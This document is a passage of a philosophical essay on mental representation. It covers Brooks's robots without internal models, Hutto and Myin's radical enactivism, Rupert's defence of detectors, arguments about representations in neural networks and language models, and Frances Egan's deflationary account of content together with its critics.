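The scrambled thermostat at least suggests a test to replace the intuition. An experimenter could rearrange a network's internal states and adjust the responses to them so that each familiar input still produced its old output. If the network then handled new inputs as well as before, it probably responded to each state separately, as the thermostat does. If it failed on new inputs, its earlier performance depended partly on the relations among the states, as a map's usefulness depends on the relations among its parts.

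## Enactivist arguments and robots built without internal models

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that found their way around busy offices without a central model of their surroundings. They are a more interesting case than a thermostat, which does so little that it is easy to deny it has representations. Enactivists hold that cognition is an organism's engagement with its surroundings rather than the processing of inner content, and some of them have used Brooks's robots as evidence.

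### Brooks's robots

Most mobile robots of the time ran a program that repeatedly built a model of the scene from sensor readings, planned a path through the model and then moved the robot. Brooks considered the model both too hard to build and unnecessary. One of his examples was an American military project to build a vehicle that could follow a paved road. The first programs tried to reconstruct the road in three dimensions from camera images, and often got it absurdly wrong. Two teams then gave up on reconstruction and succeeded with programs that found the road in the image and steered to keep the vehicle on it.

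Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. It is built from layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour by itself. Engineers might build and test a layer that avoids obstacles, for example, before adding one that heads for a goal. The layers all run at once, and each is a network of simple parts that send one another small numbers, on some robots only a single bit. No part of the robot holds a model of the whole scene, and no part controls the rest.

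Jon Connell's Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans, took this design furthest. It kept no internal state for longer than three seconds, and the modules that produced its behaviour could not send each other messages. One module used a laser scanner to find a can and drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped, without receiving any signal that a can was there. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. To get back, it followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", and the distance between its fingers determined whether the outward or the homeward rules applied.

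Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times and navigated for many hours, and it completed the whole task in one final demonstration. To an observer it seemed to be planning paths and building maps, though it did neither. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look again has little need to store what it saw. He believed this approach could eventually explain all intelligence, including human intelligence, but he called this an empirical question and admitted that nobody yet knew whether the approach would scale up.

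Neumann (2023), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, presents Herbert and a later factory robot, Baxter, as proof that complex behaviour is possible without any inner representation. This is a stronger claim than the engineering supports. Herbert had no map, but Connell connected the beam between its fingers to the grip because a can there would break the beam. Dretske counts a recruited indicator as a representation, so by his standard the beam's signal represented the can. The claim that Herbert had no representations therefore depends on the argument that receptors don't count as representations.

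Brooks himself made a weaker claim. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study with the same title as his best-known paper, quotes him protesting that he had rejected only traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals. He allowed that a robot could have "representations which are partial models of the world".

Maja Mataric's Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory, had such a model. As it wandered around an office, small groups of its parts each became tied to a landmark, such as a wall or corridor, and formed links with the groups for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer excited the group for the destination. The excitation spread along the links, adding up distances, until it reached the group for Toto's current position and indicated which way to go. The links matched the layout of the office, and Toto steered by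 them, even towards places its sensors couldn't reach. It also compared its predictions with the output of its landmark detector. Toto comes close to meeting all four of Gładziejewski's conditions for a map-like representation. It lacked only a central store of symbols for a separate program to read, because routes were computed within the map itself.

A working robot is strong evidence that a system can do a task in a certain way, but weak evidence about how any other system does it. Herbert shows that collecting cans doesn't require a map, but a human cleaner may still use one, and some harder task may require one. Brooks accepted that, for the time being, researchers could only show that some approach was sufficient for interesting intelligence. Herbert also shows how easily an observer can mistake unplanned behaviour for planned behaviour. A trained network's behaviour may likewise look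 planned whether or not the network has an internal model.

### The hard problem of content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin made a more general argument for anti-representationalism in *Radicalizing enactivism* (2013). They hold that basic minds, which include those of animals and much of human perception and skilled action, have no content. A state has content, in their sense, if it has conditions of satisfaction, meaning that things would have to be a certain way for it to be true or accurate. They call their position radical enactivism because other enactivists had kept some role for content.

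Brooks's robots have only a limited part in their case. Hutto explained it in a debate that followed an online review by Piccinini, *Radicalizing Enactivism?* If the robots count as having cognition, and if we can explain what they do without content, then cognition without content is possible. Hutto and Myin accept the reverse as well. If we need content to explain even these robots, radical enactivism is false across the board. Their main argument is therefore about content itself:

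1. A state with content has conditions of truth or accuracy.
2. A naturalistic theory has to build content out of relations that the sciences already recognise, and the usual candidate is covariation.
3. Covariation is found everywhere in nature, and one thing can covary with another without being true or false of it.
4. So covariation is not content.
5. If learning or natural selection has given a state its role, this explains why the system responds as it does, but it still gives the state no conditions of truth.
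6. So theories built on covariation do not yield content, and we have no good reason to posit it in basic minds.

Tree rings illustrate the third step. The number of rings in a trunk covaries with the tree's age. If a drought made a tree grow two rings in one year, anyone who counted them would get its age wrong, but the tree would have made no mistake. In *The given and the hard problem of content*, Salis (2022) connects this reasoning with an older argument by Wilfrid Sellars, who held that perceptual episodes cannot justify knowledge without concepts.

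Hutto and Myin call this the hard problem of content, but the name covers both a weaker and a stronger claim. One review of *Radicalizing Enactivism* describes it as a challenge to account for truth, reference, accuracy and logical properties in naturalistic terms. Another review, *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2016), quotes the book's own statement that "informational content is incompatible with explanatory naturalism". The argument supports the challenge much better than it supports the claim of incompatibility. *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* describes them as trying to show that theories of content are "utterly hopeless", but refuting the existing theories one at a time can't rule out a better one.

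The fifth step is the most disputed. One participant in the online debate pointed out that Dretske never equated content with covariation, since he also required recruitment by learning, a natural process. Hutto and Myin therefore have to show that covariation and learning together still fall short of content. They think so partly because they understand content as presenting a thing in one way and not another. A person can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that the morning star is, though both are Venus. It is hard to see how a frog's evolutionary history could make its inner state about flies as flies, and not about flies as food or as small dark moving things.

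### What replaces content

Hutto and Myin replace content with a simpler kind of directedness. On their account, a frog's snapping is directed at flies because snapping at flies fed its ancestors. The frog is sensitive to whatever covaries with flies, without receiving a message that a fly is present. If it snaps at a pellet, it fails to get food but does not form a false belief.

On their view, content depends on shared practices. As Korbak (2019) summarises it, explanations in terms of content apply only to the extent that social and linguistic practices support cognition. Such practices might matter because they provide a standard for using a word besides the speaker's own tendency to use it. For example, when a child calls a horse a dog, other people correct her. Their second book, *Evolving Enactivism: Basic Minds Meet Content* (reviewed in Nascimento 2018), develops the approach.

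Piccinini objects that the argument proves too much. Hutto and Myin agree that language has content, so by their own standards they need a naturalistic account of it, but they have argued that nothing natural can turn covariation into content. They could answer that correction by other people adds something that covariation lacks. But then they need to explain why correction by other people can create a standard of truth while correction by reward and failure in a learning animal can't.

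Piccinini also suspects that the dispute is verbal. If only states with the full properties of language count as representations, cognitive scientists can call theirs "schmepresentations" and carry on. Hutto replied that accepting that some cognition has no content would be a substantial change for the field, and that representations without content would be representations in name only. He has a point, and Ramsey made much the same complaint about scientists who define the word as they please. However, if a scientist posits a state that can misrepresent, and explains behaviour by its errors, that state is a representation in more than name.

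### Absent and abstract things

Piccinini's other objection is that some animals store food in thousands of places and find it again, and the only explanations we have for abilities on this scale involve representations. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made a more general version of this objection in 1994. They called a task "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, or things that share an abstract property but little that the senses can detect. Planning a route to a distant shop is an example of the first kind, and sorting paid bills from unpaid ones is an example of the second.

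Herbert and Toto support part of the objection. Herbert could pick up any can it could sense, but its memory lasted only three seconds, so it could not have gone back for one it had passed an hour earlier. Toto could return to a landmark on the other side of the office by using a map.

Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin replied to Clark and Toribio in 2014. They argued that tasks involving absent or abstract things can't decide the debate, because whether those tasks need representations depends on whether simpler ones do. If past encounters can change an animal, without content, so that it acts appropriately towards a thing in front of it, they can also change how it acts towards a thing that has gone. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers content directly from absence. It is less effective in Toto's case, because explaining which way the robot turned requires the details of its internal links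 and their match with the office, even for someone who refuses to call the links contentful.

Within Ramsey's framework, one can accept the match and leave the hard problem open. Hutto noted in a 2011 review of Ramsey's book that the job-description challenge concerns use as well as content, whereas the hard problem concerns only content. Ramsey leaves the source of content to philosophers, so he can accept map-like representations while agreeing with much of Hutto and Myin's case against Dretske. Hutto and Myin could reply that a stand-in with no conditions of accuracy isn't standing in for anything. But Toto would go the wrong way if its links didn't fit the office, so the links have at least a practical standard of accuracy.

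### Rupert's defence of detectors

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, defends theories based on covariation against Ramsey as well as Hutto and Myin. He does not try to say what representation is in general. In full, his proposal sets three conditions for a detector to be a mental representation:

- it helps to explain intelligent behaviour as part of a larger cognitive system;
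- it guides that behaviour partly because of what it tracks, for instance by contributing to actions towards the very thing it varies with;
- it has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as backpropagation.

Rupert gives the example of a unit that responds to a person's acquaintance John and helps the person produce the greeting "Hi, John". The person then says "Hi, John" to a stranger, Tom. We could say that the unit represents "John or Tom" and was correct, which is the disjunction problem again. Rupert answers that this would be like drawing a curve through every stray data point. It would fit past behaviour slightly better but predict new behaviour worse, so ordinary scientific method favours "John" and counts the greeting as an error. This answer is attractive, but it derives the standard of error from what makes a good model of the person, so a critic can still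 ask whether the standard belongs to the person or to the modeller.

Rupert argues against Ramsey that a relation found everywhere can still play a special role in one place. Electrostatic forces act throughout nature and help to determine how nucleic acids bond, yet nobody concludes that nucleic acids explain nothing in biology. Ramsey told Rupert in correspondence that his worry was instead that detectors do the same job in a brain as in a thermostat. Rupert replies that his three conditions make the job different.

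Hutto and Myin objected to Dretske that "bits of the world do not indicate other bits of the world." Rupert considers this irrelevant, because Dretske defined indication mathematically and was free to do so if the definition proved useful. He also responds to their demand that content present things in one way and not another. He imagines Alex, who would love to see Phosphorus (the morning star) tomorrow at dawn but rolls his eyes at an invitation to see Hesperus (the evening star) at the same hour. Rupert explains this with two vehicles that both refer to Venus, only one of which is linked to the vehicle for "appears in the morning." If he is right, the behaviour requires two vehicles but no special kind of content, which removes one of the reasons for the fifth step of Hutto and Myin's argument.

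The weakest part of Rupert's account is the condition about cognitive processes, which Facchin criticised. Engineers use backpropagation to train networks that estimate house prices as well as networks that hold conversations. If backpropagation is a distinctively cognitive process, then whether a detector in the house-price network represents anything depends largely on whether estimating prices is intelligent behaviour. However, Rupert wants only to show that no argument rules out detectors as representations in advance, and he allows that the best models of human thought may not need them.

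### Deep learning without inner symbols

Hutto and Myin wrote about organisms, but Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) apply related ideas to deep learning in *Rejecting Cognitivism*. They object to the habit of interpreting a network's activations as symbols for things in the outside world. This interpretation is modelled on the Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes marks on a tape. The person who sets up a Turing machine decides what the marks stand for, but nobody decides what a hidden unit stands for. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the symbolic interpretation comes from a philosophical view of the mind, not from anything technical.

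Engineers often take the activations from a late layer of a trained image classifier, known as an embedding, and use them as input for another task. An engineer might therefore object that representations are plainly useful. Beckmann and colleagues answer that the embedding is a representation for the engineer, who chose to use it. They add that it corresponds to a single image, not a general property, and that nobody can recover the image exactly from the embedding alone.

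Anti-representationalists are right that an engineer's use of an embedding doesn't show that the network uses it. But the classifier's own final layer depended on the same activations before any engineer used them. The embedding's loss of detail doesn't rule out representation, since a street map also leaves out most of a city's detail. An argument against one symbol for each thing doesn't affect researchers who look for representations in patterns spread over many units.

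Beckmann and colleagues propose a method they call computational phenomenology, which describes neural networks with concepts drawn from careful descriptions of lived experience. They find it unsurprising that we can't break a network's operations down into clear steps, because we can't do this with many of our own cognitive processes either. Even if this parallel is apt, a process that we can't examine by introspection can still rely on an internal model.

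### Language models and shared practices

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system first comes to have representations. Wu distinguishes statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, from states that stand for something, that the system uses in a way sensitive to what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. Wu argues that the leading theories of mind all assume some organisation of this second kind when used to explain how it first arose. Radical enactivism avoids the problem for basic minds, but faces it in explaining the step from bodily engagement to reasoning about absent or abstract things.

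Wu treats language models as a test case because they became so capable without the development or evolution that produced animal minds. If a model has only statistical encodings, it should do well where patterns of words point to the right answer and badly where those patterns don't match the content. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that fit this prediction. In some, the models' answers depended on the wording and order of the premises. In others, the models did worse when a problem kept its logical form but no longer agreed with common sense.

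The models in those studies are now at least two years old, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. People also reason worse from premises they find unbelievable, and nobody infers from this that people have no representations. Wu also argues, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, that training on the statistics of text can't in principle produce states that track causes. But much of that text describes experiments and causal relationships, so it contains more than passive observations. Wu concludes only that fluency doesn't show that language models have representations, and doesn't claim to have proved that they lack them.

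Language models are an awkward case for Hutto and Myin. A language model has no body, so it has no history of the bodily engagement with its surroundings that they regard as the basis of a mind. Yet it learned from an enormous record of the practices that, on their account, give rise to content.

Brooks would probably have stressed that language models lack a body. He held that nothing has meaning for an agent that doesn't perceive the world and take part in it. In 1991 he expected that a project to type an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge into a computer would keep struggling until the system had some form of body. Language models can answer a great many questions without one, but this doesn't establish that the answers mean anything to them. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for research on intelligence,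 and proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for software agents. A language model that runs commands and reads the results is acting in such an environment.

An enactivist could also say that text is only the product of a practice, and that learning from text is not the same as taking part in the practice. Other people hold a child to a standard, and she comes to hold herself to it. Training also corrects a model by human standards, in a sense, since it brings the model's predictions closer to what people wrote, and people may rate its answers at a later stage. Whether this is enough to make the model a participant depends on what participants must be able to do. An account of how children acquire content doesn't settle that for machines.

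Even if a language model took part in the practice, its sentences would be the obvious place to look for content. A printed timetable can be wrong about the trains because of how people use timetables, and nobody infers from this that the printing press represented the trains. An enactivist can therefore accept that a model's answers are true or false and still regard every activation that produced them as a mere causal mediator.

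## Content as an explanatory gloss

Hutto and Myin see three options for theorists who can't explain content in terms of natural relations. Such theorists can give up content, hope that someone finds a better explanation, or accept content as a basic feature of the world. Frances Egan adds a fourth option, which is to keep talking about content but treat it as part of how theorists describe a mechanism rather than as part of the mechanism.

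Egan developed this view in a series of papers and in the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, reduces it to three claims:

- When we treat a state as a representation, we do not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about.
- Content is not an essential property of a state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
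- People always attribute content for some practical purpose, as a way of describing features of the mind that have no content in themselves.

Egan deflates only content and considers vehicles as real as genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures into genes by what the structures cause and ignore many of their other chemical properties. On her account, computational theorists group brain states in the same way.

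### An adding device and its two mappings

Egan's standard example is a device that adds. Suppose that going into physical state p₁ and then p₂ always causes the device to go into p₃. If we map p₁ to 2, p₂ to 3 and p₃ to 5, the device has added 2 and 3. It computes addition in general if, under a single mapping, the states mapped to any inputs n and m always cause the state mapped to n + m.

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, splits this mapping in two. A realisation function, f_R, sorts physical states into the types that matter to the process. In an electronic adder, for instance, it might put every voltage close to five volts into one type. An interpretation function, f_I, then assigns a number to each type:

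f_R(p₁) = s₁, f_R(p₂) = s₂, f_R(p₃) = s₃

f_I(s₁) = 2, f_I(s₂) = 3, f_I(s₃) = 5

The types s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the vehicles, and the numbers are their contents. The device would go from one voltage to the next in the same way even if nobody had ever thought of numbers. We use the interpretation because it lets us describe a very large set of possible state changes with a single word, "addition".

Egan calls the numbers mathematical content. In *How to think about mental content* (2013), she held that the states in a computational theory have this kind of content essentially, because to say that a device computes a function just is to treat its inputs and outputs as representing numbers or other mathematical objects. Even then she gave a practical reason for attributing this content, and in the precis she sees little point in asking whether a brain state really represents a specific vector.

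Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains the status of mathematical content with Egan's comparison to measurement. An object with a mass of seven grams has no interesting relation to the number seven. We use the number because relations among numbers match relations among masses. Orlandi wonders whether "mathematical content" should be called content, since Egan seems to claim only that a mathematical description maps onto the states of a physical system. This doubt seems right, and Egan could accept it without changing much else. But it means that nothing in her computational theories is about anything in the way a belief is about Paris.

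### The parts of a computational theory

A theory of how people reach for objects shows what else Egan thinks a computational theory contains. Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise divide the task into three computations. The brain works out the position of the hand, in coordinates centred on the eyes, from signals about the muscles and joints. It subtracts that position from the position of the target:

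X_target − X_hand = X_difference

It then converts the difference into changes in joint angle. If the target is at (30, 40) and the hand is at (10, 25), in centimetres, the hand has to move by the difference, (20, 15).

The theory specifies the mathematical functions (here including vector subtraction), the algorithms that compute them, the internal structures those algorithms work on, and the physical realisation of both algorithms and structures. Shadmehr and Wise assign the three computations to networks in the posterior parietal, premotor and primary motor cortex. This part of the account is neutral about the surroundings. For example, a mariner who knew the distance and bearing of his ship and of a buried treasure from his home port could use the same subtraction to find his course to the treasure.

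Because of this neutrality, the mathematics alone can't explain why computing a function helps an organism do anything. Egan therefore adds what she calls the ecological component, which consists of general facts about the organism's normal environment, including reliable correlations between internal states and external conditions.

Her example is the filter in David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. The filter takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. In effect, it blurs the image to remove noise and measures how sharply the intensity changes from point to point. On Earth, sharp changes that show up in the same place at several degrees of blur usually come from something physical, such as the boundary of an object. This explains why the filter helps an animal see. In a world where light behaved differently, the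 filter would compute the same function but might be useless to the animal. The same filter could even be used for hearing.

The functions, algorithms, structures, physical realisation and ecological facts make up what Egan calls the theory proper. It includes no content about edges, hands or flies. Theorists add that content when they say, for example, that a structure in the visual system represents an edge. Egan calls this cognitive content and places it in the gloss, an informal description that accompanies the theory.

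The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability that the theorist set out to explain, which people describe as seeing what is where rather than computing a Laplacian. It helps readers follow each stage of a long process. Early in research, it can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has yet found. It also lets us classify runs of the process as accurate or mistaken. In poor light, a shadow may trigger the structure that edges normally trigger, and we then say that the visual system has mistaken a shadow for an edge. But the filter has computed its usual function correctly. It has failed only at seeing what is there, and that task comes from the theorist's question. On Egan's view, then, the standard of error belongs to the people who study the system, because the mathematics contains no mistake about the world until someone specifies a task.

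She uses a story about a textbook to illustrate how much the gloss depends on its audience. On another planet, light behaves differently, so a physical duplicate of one of our visual mechanisms responds to shadows instead of edges but still helps its owner see. A publisher wants to sell one edition on both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. The new edition explains the mechanism as well as the old one did, but it sells badly because readers on each planet need an appendix to learn how edgedows relate to what they can see.

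### What the frog's state represents

In a frog's normal surroundings, the internal state that makes it snap correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Philosophers who hoped to derive content from evolutionary function have defended each of these as the state's content. Egan thinks the choice depends on what the theorist wants to explain. A theorist studying the frog's place in its environment will say "fly", one studying how snapping keeps frogs alive will prefer "food", and one studying how the frog's visual system works will prefer "small dark moving thing".

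The choice also affects what counts as a mistake. When the frog snaps at an airgun pellet, its state misrepresents the pellet if it means "fly" or "food", but is accurate if it means "small dark moving thing". The frog is the same under all three descriptions. Fodor's disjunction problem looks much less serious on this view, since Egan never expected the causes of the state to settle which of them it represents.

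However, theorists cannot assign any content they like. An internal state can represent share prices only if it tracks them and the system uses the state in a way that contributes to the ability being explained. These requirements rule out most candidates, and the theorist chooses among the rest based on the purpose of the explanation. Even "fly" has alternatives, such as "attached part of a fly", since catching either would feed the frog equally well. Egan thinks we ignore these because we have a common word for flies but not for the alternatives.

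Orlandi, agreeing with a reply by Ramsey, finds this argument from indeterminacy unpersuasive. Our inability to say exactly what an animal's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. The frog example supports this objection. If a random burst of activity puts the frog into the state when nothing is in front of it, all three descriptions count the state as mistaken, so theorists with quite different purposes can agree on at least one error. Egan could answer that they agree only because they are all explaining how the frog catches prey. But catching prey matters to the frog whether or not anyone studies it, and a realist can appeal to the frog's interest instead of the theorist's. A realist who does so has to accept that the content of the frog's state is less precise than any English word for it.

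Orlandi also rejects the argument that content is inessential because the same kind of state could have had different content elsewhere. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. If an auditory filter computed the same function as Marr's visual filter, it would be an open question whether the two had states of the same kind. Egan counts them as the same because she classifies states by the mathematics, but whether to classify them that way is part of the dispute. Her claim that content is inessential therefore can't support deflationism by itself.

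### Success without content

Realists often argue, as Sprevak did in defending receptors, that we need content to explain why a system succeeds. Egan replies that the function computed and the normal correlations are enough. The filter computes a certain function, the places where that function gives a distinctive result are usually object boundaries, and later processes use the result to guide movement. Together, these facts explain why the animal doesn't walk into things. Adding that the filter's output represents boundaries restates the explanation in more familiar terms.

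Egan gives a similar answer to the demand, which Ramsey shares with Dretske, that content must bear on what a state does. She thinks this demand gets the order backwards, because we choose a state's content to summarise its causes and effects. Assigning the frog's state the content "fly" draws attention to what usually causes it, while "frog food" draws attention to what it leads to. This choice makes content look causally relevant, but in her view content does not explain those causes and effects.

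Orlandi's realist asks why a mathematical description fits the system so well, and answers that the system is processing vehicles that really have content. For the adder, this answer adds nothing, since the description fits because the engineer connected the parts so that it would. For the frog, the realist can say that natural selection shaped the connection between flies and snapping, and that this history gives the state its content. Egan accepts the history but denies that it picks out a single content, or that it must be the relation of interest to someone studying how the frog works today.

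Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's conditions for treating content as part of a theory and argues that some research meets them. On his reading, scientists must classify states partly by their content, and a natural relation must fix that content independently of anyone's purposes. He takes the first condition to require that a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. His example is a 2017 study of face recognition by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. He argues that two natural relations fix the content of the neural states in that study: what the states encode, and what the rest of the system can decode from them.

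Egan could move both relations into the ecological component and the causal account and still call "represents" a gloss. Up to that point, the disagreement is mostly about terminology. But Heemskerk's case could threaten her third claim. If the distinctions a system can draw left only one description of a state's content, the theorist would have no choice to make, and practical purposes would not have determined the content. Heemskerk claims less than this, since he thinks some indeterminacy is tolerable as long as the content is precise enough to explain something.

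### What is left of Ramsey's challenge

Egan tests her account against conditions drawn from Ramsey's book. The last, that a theory must not reduce representations to mere causal relays, is the core of the job-description challenge. On Egan's account, a state functions as a representation when a theory gives it a causal role in some cognitive ability and an interpretation assigns it content. Without the interpretation, it would be a causal relay. Since the interpretation belongs to the gloss, the theory proper seems to contain only relays.

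Egan accepts this and rejects Ramsey's condition. She thinks any real explanation of our ability to represent will resemble the biochemical explanation of life, which used carbon-based molecules and left out the special vital force that people had believed in. In her view, a theory that still used the notion of content at its most basic level would not have explained that ability. The gloss is meant to reassure us that the theory has explained what we asked about.

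The comparison with life only partly supports Egan. Biochemistry did away with the vital force, but frogs are still alive, and they would be even if nobody had any use for the word "alive". On Egan's view, by contrast, the content of a frog's inner state depends on the question a theorist is asking. A closer comparison would be a biologist finding that the line between living and non-living things moved with each researcher's interests. Most people would take that to show that there is no such line in nature.

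Egan's account avoids pan-representationalism because she asks only when a theory of a cognitive ability is committed to representations, so her answer has no consequences for firing pins or Venus flytraps. She doesn't offer a general theory of what makes something a representation, and she thinks there may be no interesting one. Her account explains what researchers commit themselves to when they call a hidden unit a representation, and it gives reason not to expect a further fact about the unit.

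### Finding vehicles by way of content

Critics have also attacked the other half of the account, its realism about vehicles. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that vehicles in the brain are not labeled. To find one, neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with something in the experiment, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally take the signal to represent that thing. They then revise both the content and the vehicle as results come in, and may decide, for example, that the timing of a cell's impulses matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. If scientists can identify vehicles only by assigning content, Mace and Roskies argue, combining realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content is unstable. They expect the view to collapse into realism about both or pragmatism about both.

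In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the onset of a cue is an experimental variable, not a content. The relation between the signal and the cue, which is usually causal, belongs to the theory proper. It helps determine what content a theorist will assign, but the final choice depends on the theorist's purposes. A provisional content can also guide the search for a vehicle without becoming part of the finished theory.

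Egan made the same distinction earlier in reply to William Bechtel, who had argued that research on place cells is an attempt to discover what the cells represent. Place cells are neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Egan held that the achievement was finding out what makes the cells fire and how their firing affects where the rat goes, and that saying they represent a location is then a convenience.

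Egan is probably right that a description can be indispensable for finding a mechanism without being part of the explanation. But this doesn't address a second point in Mace and Roskies's objection. If several groupings of the same physical states fit the data, something has to determine which grouping is the vehicle, and the theorist's interests are an obvious candidate. Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network exactly, but they still have to choose whether to treat single units, directions in activation space or larger patterns as the vehicles. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir raises the related worry that content about the world may determine which function a device computes. This leads to the larger question of whether computation needs content at all.

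Egan's reply to another critic, Michael Rescorla, is less convincing. Rescorla argued that Bayesian theories of perception, which treat perception as a kind of statistical inference, describe mental states only in terms of what they represent, for instance as estimates of an object's shape. Egan answers that these theories do not yet specify any internal structures and so do not posit representations in her sense. Together with her reply to Bechtel, this makes her account very hard to test against scientific practice. She counts a theory's talk of content as a gloss if the theory describes a mechanism, and says that it posits no representations if it does not.

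A commenter raised a similar objection in the online discussion of Egan's precis, arguing that theorists can't pick out the relevant correlations without already having an interpretation of the system. Egan replied that the theorist starts from an ability, looks for properties of the environment that correlate with its successful use, and tests hypotheses about which of these properties the internal states track. The commenter answered that this proved his point, because one could describe the processes in a frog purely in terms of chemistry or heat, so calling some of them a "prey-catching mechanism" already involves interpreting them. Egan granted that the ability being explained has a description in terms of content, but denied that the explanation therefore has one too.

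Egan's answer holds up, because a question in one vocabulary can have an answer in another. A cook who asks why a sauce tastes sweet can get an answer about molecules. The purpose behind the question decides which facts about the frog are worth reporting, but the facts themselves don't depend on anyone's purpose. The frog's state correlates with small moving things no matter who is asking. However, Egan also concedes that explanatory relevance is partly practical. Practical interests therefore shape the theory proper as well as the gloss, so the boundary between the two matters less than she suggests.

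A 2025 *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* asks how Egan can tell vehicles apart without using their content. Egan imagines a person on Earth and his physical duplicate on a planet whose rivers contain a different liquid that looks like water. She says we can describe the inner state they share as a thought about water or about the other liquid, just as we can describe the same temperature as 212 degrees Fahrenheit or 100 degrees Celsius. The reviewer objects that the two numbers refer to the same property, while the two words refer to different liquids. But Egan is comparing the two numbers to two descriptions of one inner state, so the liquids don't have to be the same. The more serious problem is that her comparison assumes the duplicates share a state, which someone who classifies states by the thinker's surroundings would deny.

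### Thoughts and the states that science describes

Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, accepts much of Egan's account of computational models but objects to drawing conclusions from it about thought in general. She draws on Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the space of causes, where one event brings about another, and the space of reasons, where one claim justifies another. She argues that scientists restrict their explanations to causes from the start, so if an explanation contains no relation of being about something, that is a result of the restriction and not an empirical finding.

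In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that we have to choose between the scientific picture and the everyday one. When we attribute a belief to someone, we both try to identify a cause of their behaviour and hold them to standards of rationality, and she doubts that the two can always be separated. The reply is conciliatory, but it doesn't refute Chirimuuta's point. Egan's arguments concern states that scientists posit to explain an ability. Even if those arguments succeed completely, they don't show that the thought "it is raining" has its content only for some practical purpose. She needs further arguments for that, which she gives in her book's chapters on belief and perception.

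### Eliminativism, fictionalism and deflationary realism

Eliminativists want to remove content from the sciences of the mind, and Noam Chomsky comes close to this view. He says that the phrase "representation of" has no place in Marr's theory, and that talk of what a structure represents is informal presentation. Egan agrees that content belongs to the presentation, but thinks Chomsky misses what the presentation is for. Marr wanted to explain how we see what is around us, and without the gloss his theory would describe a filter without connecting it to seeing. Egan and the eliminativists agree that the finished theory proper will not refer to content. But eliminativists expect a mature science to do without content entirely, while Egan expects it to need content for as long as people ask how they see, remember and make mistakes.

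Fictionalists also want to keep talk of neural representations, but they treat it as a useful fiction. On this view, which Sprevak explored in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013), scientists can go on using such talk and no one has to find a natural basis for content. But Sprevak raised two serious objections: the problem of finding a natural basis comes back in the end, and fictional representations can't provide the explanations that cognitive science requires. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* defends a view of this type and begins to answer the second objection.

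Egan partly avoids the second objection because her vehicles are real and so, unlike fictional objects, can have effects. A state of a frog's visual system, for example, can cause the frog to snap. But she would have to agree with Sprevak's critic of fictionalism that content, unlike the vehicle, doesn't causally explain anything.

Coelho Mollo's *Deflationary Realism* (2020) proposes a position closer to realism. On this view, cognitive scientists model the brain on public representations, such as maps, signs and sentences, because they want to explain something similar there. The model is an idealisation, like a physicist's frictionless plane, and fits the brain only in part. Our inability to say exactly what the frog's state represents is then an ordinary mismatch between a model and its target, and doesn't show that the model has missed everything. This accommodates the frog well, but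 deciding how realistic the model is requires saying which features of public representations brains share, and that brings back much of Ramsey's challenge.

Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that deflationism isn't a stable alternative to realism and eliminativism. He examines three versions and concludes that each either fails to describe scientific practice or turns into a more straightforward form of one of the two. In the frog example, Egan's view starts to look like realism about a slightly imprecise content if she emphasises that content must fit real correlations and real use, and like eliminativism if she emphasises that the theory proper is complete without content. Her view differs from both in claiming that several contents fit the facts equally well and only a purpose can decide among them, so the case for deflationism about each system is as strong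 as the evidence for that claim in that system.

### A label on one unit

Egan says that a neural network model posits representations if it gives patterns of hidden activation a causal role in some ability and assigns them contents in a gloss. For example, a unit in an image classifier might become very active when a photograph contains a dog's head, and its activity might raise the network's score for "dog". A researcher might then label the unit "dog head".

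The theory proper includes the unit's weights, the rule that turns its weighted sum into an activation, and its connections to later layers. The ecological component includes the fact that, in photographs of the kind the classifier normally receives, high activation correlates with dogs' heads. The label "dog head" is the gloss, and a researcher who wanted to know why the classifier does well on pictures of pets would find it apt. One studying how earlier layers drive the unit might prefer "three dark patches on a furry texture". If someone shows the network a mop with three buttons on it and the unit becomes active, the unit has made a mistake under the first label but not under the second. Egan would see no need to decide between the two labels.

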